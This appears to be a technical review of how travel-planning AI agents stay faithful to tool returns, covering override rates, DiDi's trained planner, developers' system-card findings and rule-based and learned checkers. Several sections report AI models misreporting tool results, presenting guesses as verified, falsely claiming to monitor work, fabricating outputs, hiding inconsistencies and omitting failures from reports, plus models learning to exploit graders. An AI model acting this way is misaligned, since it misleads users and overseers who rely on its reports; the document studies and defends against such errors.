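An agent that always repeats the values its tools return is perfectly grounded, but it also repeats their errors. If it instead corrects those values from memory, it avoids some of these errors, but its corrections are ungrounded and sometimes replace a correct value with a wrong one. Which policy is better for travellers depends mainly on how often the tools and the agent's memory are each right.

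Suppose a tool is right 98% of the time and the model's memory 60% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that they never give the same wrong answer. Out of 1,000 questions:

- In 392, the tool is right and memory is wrong (1,000 × 0.98 × 0.40).
- In 12, memory is right and the tool is wrong (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.60).
- In 8, they disagree and both are wrong (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.40).

The tool and the model's memory disagree on 412 questions, and the tool is right on 95% of those. Always following the tool is therefore the best simple choice, even though an agent that did so would have an override rate of 100% in Yang and colleagues' test. The case for following the tool is even stronger for departure times, where memory is right much less than 60% of the time.

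High override rates are therefore a reason for concern when the agent has specific grounds for doubt, such as a metro ride of 55 minutes between neighbouring stations, but they are not evidence that agents should trust their tools less in general. It is difficult to make a model more sceptical of wrong returns without also making it sceptical of correct ones. Varlamov and colleagues trained four models to resist wrong returns. In Gemma 2 9B, the training raised the rate of keeping a correct answer by 17.0 percentage points, and the model also followed correct tools more often. Mistral 7B improved more at resisting wrong returns, by 41.8 points, but it had mostly learned to distrust tools, and it followed correct ones 27.6 points less often.

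### Reporting the value and flagging the doubt

An agent that doubts a returned value can report both the value and its doubt instead of silently choosing between its sources. For example, it could say, "The route tool gives 55 minutes, which seems long for this distance, so check before you leave." This keeps the duration grounded in the tool's output and makes clear that the doubt is the agent's own.

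Varlamov and colleagues had two annotators choose the best response to 100 conflicts between a tool and a model's memory. The annotators generally preferred responses that stated the disagreement over those that followed one source without mentioning the conflict. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, so this is weak evidence that travellers would prefer the same.

Models rarely express doubt about a returned value unprompted. In *MemToC*, none of 120 answers that repeated a wrong return mentioned the conflict. In Yang and colleagues' search and code tests, 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false value included a warning to the user, and one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, produced about two-thirds of those warnings.

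In the code runs where two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, respectively, and included the correct value in 73% and 64%. Their final answers warned the user in 0% and 7%. This gap suggests that instructing the models to report conflicts might help.

There is little evidence on whether instructing models to flag conflicts helps. Yang and colleagues told six models to report conflicts and explain the basis for their answers. Adoption of the false value fell by only 1 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the tool. Because an answer that gives the false value with a warning still counts as adoption, this figure doesn't show whether the models warned users more often. Varlamov and colleagues let a small Llama model report a disagreement and withhold its answer. It then followed correct tools in 24% of cases, down from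 88%. A traveller would lose most of the correct timetable data in cases where the model misremembered. An instruction to flag doubts should therefore also require the agent to give the returned value, but neither study tested this combination.

False alarms could also make the flags useless. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of 1,000 lookups and the agent distrusts 3.2% of valid returns, the rate from the mandatory review. The agent would raise about 32 false alarms and at most 10 true ones, so at least three-quarters of its warnings would be mistaken. The 3.2% comes from one case per model and could be far off. But because most returns are correct, even a low false-alarm rate produces many mistaken warnings. Flags would be more useful if the agent had to give a checkable reason, such as two returns that contradict each other.

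Even after flagging a doubtful value, the agent has to choose one value to plan around when it books dinner. The consequences of each possible mistake are a better guide than the model's confidence. If the tool returns 55 minutes and the agent suspects 25, planning for 55 risks half an hour's wait, while planning for 25 risks losing the table. If the tool returns 25 and the agent suspects 55, it can report the 25 minutes and leave a longer gap before dinner. Extra time doesn't help if a museum may be closed on Monday, so the agent should suggest another day or advise the traveller to call ahead.

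## Evidence from a deployed travel planner and from developers' own tests

Experiments that break or alter a tool show how an agent behaves when something goes wrong. In everyday use, most tools work and the requests come from people planning real trips. Evidence closer to those conditions comes from a paper on the planner in a Chinese business travel app and from public documents in which developers describe problems they found in their own models.

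### How DiDi trained its planner

The ride-hailing company DiDi runs a business travel app, and Ning, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe its trip-planning agent in *DeepTravel*. They trained two open Alibaba models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to use six tools, which search for flights, trains, hotels, places, routes within a city and web pages. One traveller needed to get from Suzhou to the Wuhan Conference Center by 3 pm and wanted to stay near the river. The agent searched for trains and hotels, then recommended trains leaving at 06:54 and 08:06 and a hotel 233 metres from the riverside. The departure times and the distance should each match a value that a tool returned.

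Live travel data change constantly, which makes it hard for a model to learn from repeated attempts at the same request. The researchers therefore stored real flight, train and hotel results in a sandbox that they refreshed daily. When they trained against the live services instead, tool calls succeeded less often and the model showed no clear improvement.

Training began with about 1,000 example runs by another model, DeepSeek-R1. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model attempted each request eight times, and training made the better-scoring attempts more likely. Two verifiers, both DeepSeek-R1 with written instructions, scored the attempts.

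The first verifier reads the request and the final itinerary and judges whether the plan is complete, logical and in line with the traveller's requirements. A plan that fails this check scores 0. The second verifier goes through every tool return, one at a time, and checks whether the agent made the call correctly and whether the itinerary accurately reflects the result. It has a separate verdict for each kind of error.

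Let F = 1 if the plan passes the first verifier, and let cᵢ = 1 if it passes the comparison with tool return i. For n returns, the reward is

r = F · c₁ · c₂ · … · cₙ

A plan with one wrong departure time thus gets the same score, 0, as a plan that invents every train. An attempt's effect on training depends on how its score compares with those of the other seven. If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, the scores don't differ, and the harness saves the request to try again later.

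Checking the returns one at a time probably misses some errors. A dinner price that no tool returned doesn't conflict with any single return, so it could pass every comparison. A trip total that combines a train fare from one return with a hotel price from another can't be checked against either return alone. The method could also reject a good plan. If the agent searches the wrong day and then corrects itself, the final plan rightly disagrees with the first return.

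### Training without the return check

Ning and colleagues trained the 8B model again with one verifier removed to measure what each verifier contributes. The hard requests in the table include no budget or personal preferences.

| 8B model | Pass rate, hard requests | Pass rate, app users' requests | Plans that people passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.64% | 40.00% | 58% |
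| Trained with both verifiers | 20.24% | 49.75% | 70% |
| Trained without the return check | 5.25% | 32.45% | 58% |
| Trained without the feasibility check | 18.24% | 26.52% | 66% |

Without the return check, the pass rate on hard requests was 5.25% instead of 20.24%. That is lower than the model's 12.64% before reinforcement learning. The first verifier isn't given the tool returns, so a model trained only on its verdicts may learn to write plans that look complete and logical whether or not they match those returns.

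The comparison is partly circular, though, because the two pass-rate columns come from the same verifiers that supplied the reward, and a model trained without a check will naturally do worse on a test that includes it. Human graders, who are more independent, passed 70% of the plans from the full version (35 of 50) and 58% from the version without the return check (29 of 50), but with so few plans this gap could be chance. On app users' requests, removing the feasibility check hurt performance more than removing the return check. The return check probably helps, but a traveller may well notice less difference than the fall from 20.24% to 5.25% suggests.

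### Error rates in the travel app

Ning and colleagues collected 6,224 requests that people made in the app from June to August. In the version of their paper for KDD 2026, a data-mining conference, they report that 84.42% of the planner's itineraries were free of factual hallucination.

That percentage comes from human graders who saw only a sample of the 6,224 requests. The researchers don't give the sample size next to the result, but elsewhere they mention 200 random cases per evaluation set, which would be about 3% of the requests. However, a simple count out of 200 always gives a multiple of 0.5%, and 84.42% isn't one. The smallest sample that could give 84.42% is 77 plans, with 65 of them free of hallucination. The 95% interval would run from about 79% to 89% with 200 plans and from about 75% to 91% with 77.

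The other 15.58% only approximates the share of itineraries that misreport a tool return. The grading guide's definition of hallucination covers invented content, such as a flight that doesn't exist, but also logical errors, which a plan can contain even if every value is right. Accurate pricing is a separate criterion, so a wrong fare might not count as a hallucination.

Two of the published figures also conflict. An itinerary was supposed to meet all seven of the graders' criteria to pass. The overall pass rate was 82.58%, but only 76.62% of itineraries met one particular criterion. If both figures covered the same plans and used the same rule, the overall rate could not have exceeded 76.62%. The overall rate may come from a different sample, because 76.62% would fit 59 plans out of 77, but no whole number of plans out of 77 gives 82.58%.

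The evidence that training reduced errors comes from 50 of the app users' requests. Factual error rates reached 50% before reinforcement learning, even for the model that had already learned from the example runs, and fell below 20% afterwards. In a sample of 50, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of 37% to 63%, and an observed 20% with 11% to 33%. These ranges don't overlap, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

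Although 15.58% of plans contained an error, the error rate per value may be very low. By default, the planner recommends at most two outward journeys, two hotels and two return journeys. If such a plan contains 24 checkable values and the errors are independent, about 0.7% of the values are wrong. In VeriTrip, even the best models got about a third of cells wrong. Training on grounding may explain part of this difference, but VeriTrip required exact matches, while DiDi's graders looked for invented content.

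### The planner's automatic grader

For requests that people didn't grade, the reward system used in training also determined which itineraries passed. It had also been used to filter the example runs and rate the difficulty of the training requests. A model trained on a grader's scores may learn to exploit what the grader misses, and testing with the same grader can't detect this.

The automatic grader and people agreed on 82% of a sample of 200 plans and disagreed on the other 36. Some agreement occurs by chance. For example, two graders who each passed 80% of plans at random would agree on 68% of them.

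The automatic grader seems to be stricter than people. In the 2025 version of the paper, it passed 62.77% of the 32B planner's itineraries for app users and about half of those for synthetic requests. People passed 41 of 50 itineraries drawn from both groups, or 82%. The difference may come from errors that people missed, since the grader reads every tool return and someone who reads only the itinerary could easily miss a train time that is 20 minutes off.

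Human graders confirmed that the planner improved a great deal, passing 19 of 50 itineraries from the original Qwen3-32B and 41 of 50 after training. They passed 36 of 50 from DeepSeek-R1, so the trained planner's lead of five itineraries is too small to be conclusive.

### A tool result that the model changed

With each major model, developers publish a system card covering the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes automated tests in which the model sometimes misreported what a tool had returned when the result was wrong or surprising. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

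The user gets the right number, but the statement about the tool is false and hides the fact that the tool is broken.

Anthropic used an attribution graph, a map of which internal features influence an output, to trace how the model arrived at 491. The graph showed two competing mechanisms. One read the tool result and pushed the output towards a number ending in 92. The other pushed it towards a number ending in 91, based on an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it called the tool. The second mechanism had the stronger effect. The researchers conclude that the model didn't set out to deceive anyone.

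After the model wrote 491, however, features related to deception and false information became active. A version of the model trained to describe such activity in words produced the sentence "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers let the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic infers that the model recognised the discrepancy after creating it. The model may only have represented the statement as false, which doesn't require an intention to mislead.

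In travel planning, the competing value could come from the traveller. If someone asks for "the 8.15 to Lyon" and the timetable returns 08:14, the plan might list 08:15. This is a guess based on one maths problem, and the company gives no rate for this kind of error in Opus 4.6.

### Tests for invented results and unreported problems

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test with 500 prompts that ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database, although it has no tools. The model fails if it makes up the output and leads the user to believe that it ran a tool. Opus 4.8 did better than any other Claude model in the comparison.

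The researchers built this test from prompts on which Opus 4.6 had failed, and they caution that this lowers its score. It can also make other models look more reliable than they are. Suppose two models each invent output on 10% of all possible prompts, but mostly on different ones. The second would score much better on a test built from the first model's failures, even though the two are equally unreliable.

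In another test, Anthropic gave models the record of a coding task that had partly failed, for example with failing tests or missing features, and asked for a summary. Opus 4.8 left out important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

That 3.7% rate doesn't hold for longer tasks. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, the later Claude Opus 5 misled the reader in 59% of its incomplete runs. The tests differ in several ways, but Anthropic warns that its records are shorter than many of the sessions in which the problem occurs. A different model had also written those records, so Opus 4.8 was summarising work it hadn't done.

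In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A travel-planning agent with the same tendency might deliver an itinerary without mentioning that the hotel search had failed.

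In a related test, Claude models analysed data with planted flaws. In some cases, the existing code replaced broken measurements with 0, much as a faulty fare tool might return €0 after a failed lookup. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model never to report the resulting false numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 5 also found the flaws every time. These tests use small programs and datasets, so they are probably easier than real work.

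### Cases from training and everyday work

Some of the most detailed examples come from the company's own staff. A researcher asked Opus 4.8 to verify which model had produced a set of transcripts. Opus 4.8 sent a subagent, which couldn't confirm the answer and returned Opus 4.7 as a guess. Opus 4.8 then presented the guess as fact and added, "I verified this myself." It had checked only minor details, and the correct answer was Haiku 4.5. A check that only compared model names would have passed the claim, because Opus 4.8 repeated the name the subagent returned but left out that it was a guess.

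Anthropic reports that in another session, Opus 4.8 kept telling a user that it was monitoring proposed code changes. Sometimes no monitoring agent was running, and at other times the agent was reading the wrong data source and missing failures. The user discovered several failures themselves. A travel-planning agent could make the same kind of false claim about watching a fare.

Anthropic used automated tools to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. The review found that the model had sometimes made up program output, file contents or citations for work it hadn't done. In rarer cases, the model's final answer differed slightly from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. For example, it repeatedly settled on a score of 0.85 and then wrote 0.82. Most of these cases involved estimates or numbers read from figures, and the model gave no reason for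 the change.

An early version of Opus 5 also made an error that resembles a wrong trip total. While auditing expenses, it noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count the receipt twice. It planned in its reasoning to mention the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without any note.

In an evaluation question about a company's working capital, Opus 5 correctly subtracted 2,400 from 5,700 and got 3,300, which wasn't one of the answer options. It chose $3,600 instead and presented this as the result of the calculation. In its reasoning, it had decided to leave out the total for current liabilities because that figure would have exposed the inconsistency, so the reader couldn't redo the subtraction. Readers also can't check the total in a travel plan that leaves out the fares and room prices behind it.

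### How often this happens

Anthropic found answers at least as misleading as the working-capital one in less than 0.01% of the Opus 5 completions it monitored during internal use. The share of tasks affected could be higher. If a completion is a single model output and a long task takes 200 of them, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to 2% of such tasks. Many completions also contain no tool result to misreport, so the rate is lower than it would be among answers that cite one.

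The monitoring system can count only the cases it detects. The working-capital answer was easy to identify because the model's reasoning contradicted it. A model that accidentally copies a departure time from the wrong row may produce no such contradiction, so the monitor would have to compare the time with the timetable.

Internal and external users who tried Opus 5 before release complained about overconfident statements and fabricated data, which suggests that unsupported claims weren't exceptionally rare. Claude Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the card against internal records and noted that it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. It also flagged reports that Opus 5 passed on subagents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic revised the card and called the review broadly reasonable.

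Anthropic's broadest measure is an automated audit of about 3,200 test sessions per model, in which one model sets up difficult situations and another scores the responses. The audit's "input hallucination" category covers invented or misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages. Opus 5's average score in this category was slightly worse than those of other recent models, but the difference was within the expected noise. Anthropic cautions that such scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the choice of scenarios. They don't measure what share of ordinary answers misreport a tool's output.

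Cases like these show that a model makes a particular error, and repeated tests can show whether a new version makes it more or less often. To estimate how often users encounter the error, a developer would have to randomly sample finished tasks, including those that no monitor flagged, and compare every reported value with the trace.

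## Checking a plan by rule and by required sources

Comparing every value in a plan with the trace takes a person a long time, but a program can do much of the work with fixed rules. The same plan and trace then always produce the same verdict, and each rejection comes with a reason. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Save every tool return unaltered, with the arguments and time of the call.
2. List the plan's claims, and record what each value refers to.
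3. Convert times, currencies and units to a common form, so that "8.14 am" becomes 08:14.
4. Match each value to a tool return.
5. Recompute derived values, such as the trip total, from returned values.
6. Compare bindings: the item, day, unit, travel mode and number of people.
7. Mark every claim that is left as unsupported.

No published checker seems to run all seven steps on itineraries, but researchers in other fields have built most of the parts.

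### Saving the returns and listing the claims

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, describe how to keep such records when AI agents produce research results. The agent saves the code for each call, then the complete raw output next to it, and keeps failed calls on record. The archive of their example run includes a list of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files. If someone later changed 08:14 to 08:40 in a saved timetable, its hash would no longer match. The researchers ran only part of their framework, on two short mathematical claims, so they have no figures on how many errors it finds.

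A hash doesn't show where a record came from. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) has the harness sign a receipt for every call with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge a receipt for a search that never ran. In a test on 1,800 simulated responses, 1,200 of them with planted errors, the system caught 94.2% of references to invented calls and 87.6% of misstated result counts, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Signing wouldn't help if an agent wrote a missing document itself and then read it back, because the file tool really ran.

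The harness should save both the data the service sent and the text the model read. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compares tool texts that omit important disclosures with versions that include them. In one example, the text for the year 1920 begins "Found 20 document(s)", and the agent reports that the archive contains exactly 20. If the tool shows only the first 20 results, that answer matches the text but is wrong. Models acting as verifiers reversed most of their verdicts once they saw the omitted information.

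Listing the claims in a plan is the step least suited to fixed rules. If the agent fills in tables, as in VeriTrip, a program can read each cell along with its row. A prose itinerary usually needs a language model to pick out the claims, and any claim the model misses goes unchecked. Eigner and colleagues freeze the list before checking starts, so that nobody can swap a claim for one that is easier to confirm.

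### Tolerances, rounding and expired returns

Solatorio's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) defines four ways a displayed number can match a stored one: exactly, after rounding, through an equivalent notation such as K for thousand, or within a set margin if the text includes a word such as "about". In his demonstration, the stored growth rate of the Philippine economy is 5.692%, to three decimals. The model writes 5.69%, which gets a warning under the exact-match rule.

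The rounding rule accepts larger differences than it appears to because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If a travel app allowed rounding to the nearest ten minutes, a plan that gives 44 minutes would match a returned value of 36, since both round to 40. Eigner and colleagues instead treat a rounded number as an interval set by its own digits, so 0.37 covers values from 0.365 up to 0.375. Under that rule, 44 minutes covers only 43.5 to 44.5, so it doesn't match 36. A plan that gives 40 minutes is ambiguous because the figure may be exact or rounded to the nearest ten. When the choice could change whether the values match, their framework tests both readings.

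Departure times in an itinerary should match the tool's values to the minute. Durations could be rounded up to the next five minutes but not down, so that the plan never allows too little time. A fare converted from 90 Swiss francs to euros is a derived value, and the exchange rate should also come from a tool return.

A value can also go out of date before the traveller reads the plan. If a tool returns a fare of €64 at 09:00 and the price rises to €79 at noon, a plan that lists €64 is still grounded, but it misleads someone who reads it that evening. The checker therefore needs a maximum age for each kind of value, perhaps minutes for fares and weeks for opening hours. Once a value has passed its limit, the harness can repeat the call, or the plan can list the fare as "€64 when checked at 09:00". If the trace then contains two fares for the same train, the checker needs a rule for which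 one to use, normally the newer.

### The invented itinerary, step by step

The simplest automatic check searches the trace for each number in the plan. In the invented itinerary, it flags 08:40, €30 and €284, because no tool returned them. It passes the Monday opening hours and the 22-minute metro ride, because the tools returned 10:00–18:00 and 22.

| Claim in the plan | Number search | After recomputation | After binding check |
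|---|---|---|---|
| Train at 08:40 | flagged | flagged | contradicted: this train leaves at 08:14 |
| Museum on Monday, 10:00–18:00 | passes | passes | contradicted: closed on Monday |
| Metro ride, 22 minutes | passes | passes | contradicted: 22 minutes is by car |
| Dinner, €30 each | flagged | flagged | unsupported: no price returned |
| Total of €284 | flagged | passes: 64 + 220 | wrong input: one fare for two people |

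Recomputation makes the result worse here, because it clears the total. Only two of the five errors are still flagged.

A checker that may combine any numbers in the trace will also find accidental matches. The average of the two travel times, 38 and 22 minutes, is 30, which would "explain" the invented dinner price. Comparing units rules out this match, but a safer method is to define the permitted calculations in advance. For this trip, the total should be

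fare per person × travellers + room price × nights = 64 × 2 + 110 × 2 = €348

The binding check needs more than a list of numbers. It compares the day of the museum visit with the days in the returned record, the travel modes for the metro ride, and the number of people for the total. It also makes the verdict on the train more specific, because once the checker has identified the train, it can report that 08:40 contradicts the timetable.

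Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a checker with similar rules. Before finishing, the agent must submit each answer with the tool returns and calculation behind it. The checker confirms that the calls succeeded and cover the right entity and dates, then repeats the calculation. A contract, written in advance for each task, lists the required answers and permitted calculations.

In 288 cases with planted faults, Liu's checker never let an agent finish wrongly, while an existing completion check let agents finish wrongly in 252. Liu then removed one rule at a time. Without the recomputation rule, the checker accepted all 36 answers whose values had changed after retrieval. Without the rule comparing entities and dates, it accepted 12 of the 36 answers with a wrong entity or date, and other rules caught the remaining 24.

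The planted faults closely match the rules, and Liu acknowledges that this favours the checker. A second experiment used new tasks and let agents continue after a rejection. In 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, no agent stopped too early under Liu's rules, while 40 did under the existing controller. The rules didn't noticeably reduce useful work, since agents finished with adequate support in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 under the controller.

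All of Liu's tasks were synthetic, and each came with a contract. A travel company would have to write its own contracts, and a flawed plan could still pass if a contract left out something important, such as a museum's last-entry time.

Eigner and colleagues recommend testing a check by changing one item and running the check again. For example, a tester could swap the labels in a copy of the route result so that 22 minutes belongs to the metro. A number search gives the same verdict before and after the swap, which shows that it doesn't test the travel mode. The tester should also read a sample of the rejections, since most of the binding failures in NumTrace's first scoring run were the scoring program's mistakes.

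### Making the agent name its source

A checker that searches a long trace for a matching number can find one by coincidence, as often happened in the files of the scientific agents that Alfaqeeh and colleagues audited. If the agent has to name the source of each value, the checker can compare the value with only the tool output the agent named.

A developer can ask for sources in the prompt alone. The instructions in Google's sample planner require a source after every fact from a tool and forbid place identifiers that the search tool didn't return. The published code doesn't check whether the finished plan follows these instructions.

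In Solatorio's design, the model puts each number in a tag that identifies a stored record, and the program that displays the answer checks the number against that record. The program marks matching numbers as verified and shows untagged numbers without a mark.

The comparison doesn't check the words around the number. If a plan describes a 22-minute metro ride but tags the 22 with the record for driving, the number still gets its mark. The trip total gets no mark because the system doesn't yet handle derived values. The check also depends on the model adding tags. In Basu's system, which also uses tags, models added them in about 85% to 92% of responses.

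A checker also has to confirm that a source belongs to the claim it is attached to. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note that a valid citation and a valid log can both accompany the wrong claim. For example, an itinerary for Friday might carry the genuine record of a run that planned Saturday. Their system combines the exact words of the claim, the source text, the source's version and the steps that led to the answer in one record. It detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps between records. When the researchers swapped claims, the combined record revealed 99% of the swaps, compared with 18% for a citation with a separate log.

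A record can be intact even if the source doesn't support the claim. One optional rule in the system accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the source. "Metro ride, 22 minutes" would pass if the source said "22 minutes by car", because two of the claim's four words match. Hu and colleagues report that this rule accepted all 16 claims they had designed to exploit it, and they treat whether the source supports a claim as a separate question from whether the record is intact.

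### A source for every sentence

In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B to write a source record along with each sentence. The model answers questions about images using seven tools, including text recognition, web search and a calculator. Each record names a tool call, quotes the supporting text and labels the sentence's relation to it as quotation, compression (a faithful summary) or inference (a conclusion or calculation). For a question about when a manufacturer shown in a picture first entered motorcycle racing, the records attributed the manufacturer's identity to an image description and the date to a web search.

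After training on examples, the model went through reinforcement learning with the reward

r = A · T · (1 + 0.5C)

A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. T is 1 only if every record names a real call, quotes its output accurately and gives a relation that holds. C is the share of tool calls cited in valid records. A correct answer with valid records for two of its three calls gets a reward of about 1.33, but one invented quotation reduces the reward to 0.

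| Training | Correct answers | Answers with valid records | Tool calls, 2,550 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of tool use only | 70.9% | no records | 4,949 |
| Examples with source records | 73.6% | 77.5% | 4,034 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 93.6% | 3,486 |
| The same, without T | 74.6% | 91.7% | 3,839 |
| The same, without C | 75.1% | 87.3% | 4,251 |

Writing source records didn't make the answers less accurate, and the fully trained model made 30% fewer tool calls than the one trained only on tool use. The records also came closer to the reference records during reinforcement learning, as their F1 score (which combines precision and completeness) rose from 70.7% to 90.5%.

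Dropping T lowered the share of answers with valid records by only two points, while dropping C lowered it by six, even though Yu and colleagues credit T with keeping the records faithful. C probably had the larger effect because it counts only calls cited in valid records, so it also rewards valid records.

A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a tool return, but deciding whether it supports the sentence requires a person or a model. In these tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro made that decision, so the 93.6% depends on its judgment. For the metro ride, a record could quote "22 minutes" accurately and leave out "by car". Requiring the agent to quote the whole entry would at least show the judge the travel mode. Yu and colleagues also caution that a valid record doesn't prove the model relied on that source internally.

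### Rejecting reports with untraceable numbers

Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, describes agents that analyse X-ray observations, mostly of black holes. The agents that analyse data, search the literature and review results must each end a task with a report. A program called the validator accepts a number in the report only if it has one of three sources:

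- the cited output of a tool from the project's toolkit, which contains only tools that people wrote or that passed a set of checks;
- the cited research request;
- a stated location in a cited paper, which the validator doesn't look up because text extracted from PDF files is unreliable.

The validator doesn't accept output from an agent's own shell commands, or files and web pages the agent has read, as sources. It also excludes failed calls, runs on synthetic data and anything computed from either. Each cited output must still match its recorded hash. The validator returns rejected reports to the agent with the reasons.

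Under these rules, a travel planner couldn't use a document it wrote itself to support a price, or include a €0 fare from a failed lookup in the trip total. A planner that reads museum websites would need an approved tool to extract the opening hours, since the web page alone wouldn't count as a source. Another drawback is that the rules accept numbers from the request, so a departure time the traveller misremembered would count as having a source.

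The validator checks that a number appears in the cited output, but Zhou notes that it doesn't check whether the number came from the right place in that output. It would therefore pass both the Monday opening hours and the 22-minute metro ride.

Zhou gives no count of rejected reports. The published rejection counts, such as 68 of 386 submissions, are for new analysis tools. The closest evidence comes from six attempts to reproduce 14 published measurements. Two attempts obtained all 14, and the other four reported the measurements they lacked as "not measured".

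In one of those four runs, an agent computed two of the missing values with shell commands and reported them to the lead agent. The lead left them out because the calculation hadn't subtracted the background signal. The omission is consistent with the validator's rules, but it doesn't show that the validator stopped anything. The prompts had also told the agents that there was no penalty for admitting failure. Like an evidence contract, this gave them an acceptable way to finish without a value.

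### Letting code carry the values

A developer can avoid many copying errors by having code put the values into the plan. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), the model writes the name of a data field where a value belongs, and a program replaces the name with the stored value. A travel planner could write the name of the train's departure-time field, and the program would print 08:14. The model can still type a price or time itself, so the developer would also have to reject any that didn't come from a field.

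The model can also choose the wrong field. If it puts the driving time after "metro ride", the program will still print 22 minutes. It's safer to insert the whole entry, with its label, so that the plan reads "22 minutes by car". The museum entry would then include "closed Monday" even if the plan scheduled the visit for Monday. A traveller might notice the conflict, but the program needs a separate rule to reject the visit.

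Code can also do the arithmetic. *CIFQA* (2026) describes a system for financial questions in which programs look up interest rates and perform every calculation. A language model then turns the results into prose, and it could still misstate a correct result. In the system described in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), a program checks that the call record contains the evidence for each completed step. A model also writes the final reply there, after the checks, and according to the paper they don't guarantee that the reply is faithful.

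Some planners, such as the one that reached 97% on TravelPlanner, leave the choice of trains and hotels to a solver, a program that searches for a combination meeting all the constraints. In a typical design, the model translates the request into constraints and the solver reads the travel data directly, so the model never has to copy a departure time. But if the model enters Saturday instead of Friday, or one traveller instead of two, the solver will produce a plan that meets those constraints but doesn't match the request.

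When code moves values into a plan, the plan depends on that code being correct. A template that printed times in the wrong time zone would make every departure time wrong, although such a consistent error is easier to find than an occasional miscopy. Ordinary tests may still miss it. When Zhou planted 65 defects in the astrophysics toolkit, the automatic checks stopped 18. A language model reviewing the code caught 46 of the other 47, but it also rejected 40 of 69 changes without planted defects.

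Templates work best for values that have their own field. A sentence such as "the restaurant is a short walk from the museum" describes a duration in words, and a rule can check it only if someone has decided how many minutes count as short.

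## Checking a plan with trained detectors and model judges

Fixed rules work when a claim contains a value that a program can look up, but many sentences in an itinerary contain no such value. "You'll have plenty of time to get to dinner" is false if the traveller has 30 minutes and the metro takes 38, but it has no number to compare. A plan may also paraphrase, writing "shut at the start of the week" where the tool returned "closed Monday". And a search for wrong values won't find something the plan leaves out, such as a museum's last-entry time.

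Checking sentences like these requires a program that interprets language. Developers use either a trained detector, which is a model (often a small one) that has learned from labelled examples to mark errors, or a model judge, which is a general-purpose model that follows written grading instructions.

### Building a dataset of errors

Ivanov and colleagues built ToolHACE to train and test detectors on answers written after a tool call. It contains 48,741 dialogues (37,135 for training and 11,606 for testing), each with one of five labels. The travel examples in the table are invented.

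| Label | Meaning | Example in a travel plan |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | agrees with the tool return and answers the request | train at 08:14, as returned |
| Answer mismatch | contradicts the tool return | train at 08:40 |
| Overgeneration | adds content that the return doesn't support | "the museum is rarely crowded" |
| Missing tool | claims or offers an action that no available tool can perform | "I can reserve your table", with no booking tool |
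| Undergeneration | omits something the request needed | no mention of the last-entry time |

Binding errors have no separate label. If the tool had returned 38 minutes by metro and 22 by car, a plan that listed the metro ride as 22 minutes would be labeled an answer mismatch.

The researchers planted most of the errors in dialogues from ToolACE, an existing collection of tool-use conversations. They created contradictions by changing the tool return and leaving the answer unchanged. For example, changing 08:14 to 08:40 in a returned timetable makes the 08:14 in the answer wrong, and the researchers know exactly where that error is. Some edits changed single values, and others replaced a whole record, such as all the details of one train with those of another. They created unsupported content by deleting fields from the return or having a model add sentences to the answer.

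A detector may be able to spot planted errors without reading the tool return. In an early version, 99% of the missing-tool answers ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". Answers with additions were also unusually long, and those with omissions were unusually short. The researchers reworded the endings and added correct answers with the same patterns.

Before making these changes, the researchers had three model judges review the test examples and kept the 90.6% whose labels at least two judges accepted. This removed bad labels but probably also some difficult cases, which would make the test easier. In a sample of 500 examples, human annotators agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the type.

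### Finding an error and locating it

At the response level, a detector only has to decide whether an answer contains an error and of what type. At the span level, it has to mark the wrong words. The usual score for both is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are right) and recall R (the share of errors that the detector finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If an answer has eight errors and a detector marks ten passages, six of them correctly, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is about 0.67, or 67 on the researchers' 100-point scale.

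A marked passage counts as correct only if the characters it shares with the true one make up more than 75% of all the characters the two cover. This rule is harsh on short values. If the error is "08:40" and the detector marks "at 08:40", they share five of eight characters, so the detector gets no credit even though a reader would see the error at once.

| Detector | Training data | Span F1, average | Span F1, contradictions | Response F1, average |
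|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 78.95 | 71.79 | 95.40 |
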